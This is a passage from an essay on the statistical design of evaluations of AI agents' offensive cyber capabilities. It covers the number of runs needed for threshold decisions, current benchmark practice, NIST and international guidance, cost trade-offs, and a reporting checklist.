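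Ten runs are too few to show that an agent's success rate is below the 10% threshold, because even ten failures leave an upper bound of 26%. Four successes in ten runs would be enough to show that the rate is above the threshold, because the lower bound would be 15%. To show that the rate is below 10%, the evaluator needs at least 29 runs if all of them fail, and more if she wants to allow for occasional successes.

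| Successes allowed | Runs needed for an upper bound below 10% | Chance of clearing an agent whose true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 41% |
| 1 | 46 | 60% |
| 2 | 61 | 72% |
| 4 | 89 | 87% |

The evaluator must choose a row before testing starts. If she plans 29 runs, sees one success and extends the test to 46, the agent gets a second chance to pass, and the 5% limit on the probability of wrongly clearing it no longer holds. A developer with a fairly safe agent has a good reason to pay for 89 runs, because a 29-run test would fail to clear the agent more often than not. When the interval includes the threshold, the cautious decision is to keep the restrictions until there are more data.

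The upper bound accounts only for random variation in the runs. An attacker may have a better harness, a larger token budget or unfiltered access, and the target network may differ from the range. The evaluator should therefore test the agent under the strongest conditions she considers realistic. An upper bound of 8% from a weak harness could be worse evidence of safety than an upper bound of 12% from a strong harness.

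### Current practice

Few published evaluations follow anything close to this plan. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) covers 81 papers, 19 of which introduce benchmarks or evaluations.

| Main metric | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail success or pass@k | 11 |
| Partial credit for milestones or stages | 4 |
| Comparison with human teams | 2 |
| Measures weighted by difficulty | 2 |

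Pass-or-fail scores can be analyzed carefully, but they are often hard to compare across benchmarks. One benchmark reports success within three attempts, several within five and another within ten. An agent that succeeds in 20% of single runs on every task would score 49%, 67% and 89% respectively.

He et al. also say that multi-run evaluation and objective measures of difficulty are rarely used together, because both raise the cost. They conclude that single runs are unreliable, and cite Erdem's success rates of 25% to 85%. The conclusion is right, but that range describes differences between models. Erdem's study offers better evidence, which is that each model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

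The survey also notes that realistic benchmarks often have too few scenarios for a reliable statistical comparison, and that current agents succeed so rarely on some of these benchmarks that the agents' scores hardly differ.

### Official guidance

Governments have begun to recommend many of the steps in the plan. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they measure in advance, run several trials per item, use power analysis where possible, and report uncertainty. It also recommends small pilot runs, full logs, and preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments and even drafting the report before testing begins. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document excludes evaluations of agents from its scope but says many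 of its practices apply to them. It offers little on threshold decisions beyond suggesting that evaluators consider worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

Evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results on another. The document suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test, but this can leave too few test tasks when tasks are scarce. In the plan above, it would leave about 25 of the 100 tasks. With four runs each, the power to detect a 10-point difference would drop from 84% to 31%. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the sets is usually what matters. For a comparison of agents, it makes more sense to calculate the size of the final set first and tune on the remaining tasks, as long as the two sets stay separate.

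In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists its sections on choosing objectives, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The comment period ended on 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of agents, a subject the researchers considered directly relevant. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST asked in August for comments on another draft, a four-stage method for organisations that design their own tests.

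The statistical report AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, covers the analysis in the most depth. It applies mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST explains in its summary that the usual standard error is valid for performance on similar questions but too large for performance on the fixed benchmark. A mixed model can narrow the intervals for similar questions, but it requires more assumptions.

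Such a model can also show differences that an average hides. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies. But compared with the fallacy set, their answers on the table set were more consistent when a question was repeated, and their performance varied more from question to question. An evaluator with money for more runs should therefore add new questions to the table set and repeat existing questions in the fallacy set.

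### Can evaluators afford this?

Critics can reasonably object that such standards suit short CTF tasks but not attacks that use 100 million tokens. At a hypothetical $100 per run, the 780 runs needed to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one on The Last Ones would cost $78,000, and the result might arrive after both models were obsolete. If only large companies can meet the standards, independent evaluators may publish nothing, which would be worse than publishing ten runs with wide intervals.

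The objection is correct about sample sizes on large ranges, but most of the plan requires almost no extra runs. An evaluator with ten runs per agent can still define the estimand, randomise the order, fix the exclusion rules, publish every outcome and give an interval. She then has to limit her claims to what ten runs can support, such as that the agents differ by a very large amount or that an agent has succeeded at least once.

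An evaluator can also get more information from each run by comparing step counts instead of completion rates. If step counts on a range have a standard deviation of about 7 (Mythos Preview's was at least that), detecting a difference of six steps takes about 21 runs per agent, half the number needed to tell a 30% completion rate from 60%. Step counts are a less direct measure, though, because six easy steps may matter less than one hard one.

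Sequential stopping saves runs when the difference between the agents is large. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, says that the savings depend on difficulty and that reliable early stopping needs a valid sequential rule. The savings are small when the two agents are nearly equal, which is also when the comparison needs the most runs.

*EarlyEval* (2026) shortens runs instead. It predicts from an agent's first actions whether the run will succeed, and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. The method learned from past runs by other agents, and in a test with 16 agents its ranking had a correlation of 0.991 with the ranking from full runs. Only three agents moved, each by one place. That is impressive for a leaderboard, but evaluators often want to compare agents in neighbouring places. Predictions based on older agents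 could also fail for a new agent that recovers late in a run, so the method seems unsuitable for threshold decisions until someone has tested it on such agents.

The International Network does not say which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. Rules set in advance and complete reporting are the obvious candidates, since nobody can reconstruct them later, whereas another laboratory can add runs. A government that intends to act on a threshold has less excuse for a small sample. Even 89 runs at $100 each would cost $8,900, which is little compared with the harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

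### Reporting checklist

1. State the estimand, including the tasks or ranges to which the claim applies.
2. Give the smallest difference or the threshold that matters, and the reason for choosing it.
3. Show the power calculation, with the assumed success rates and variances.
4. Give the number of tasks, the runs per agent on each, and the order of the runs.
5. Publish the pinning record, the token budget and all time limits.
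6. Publish the dated rules for retries, exclusions, refusals and stopping, with any departures from them.
7. Count successes, failures, refusals, provider errors and replaced runs separately for each agent.
8. Report the difference between the agents with an interval, and say whether the interval covers chance in the runs, the tasks or both.
9. For a threshold decision, report the upper bound and the conditions under which it holds.
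10. Give tokens, dollars and cost per success, with the date of the prices.
11. Release the result of every run, and the logs where security allows.
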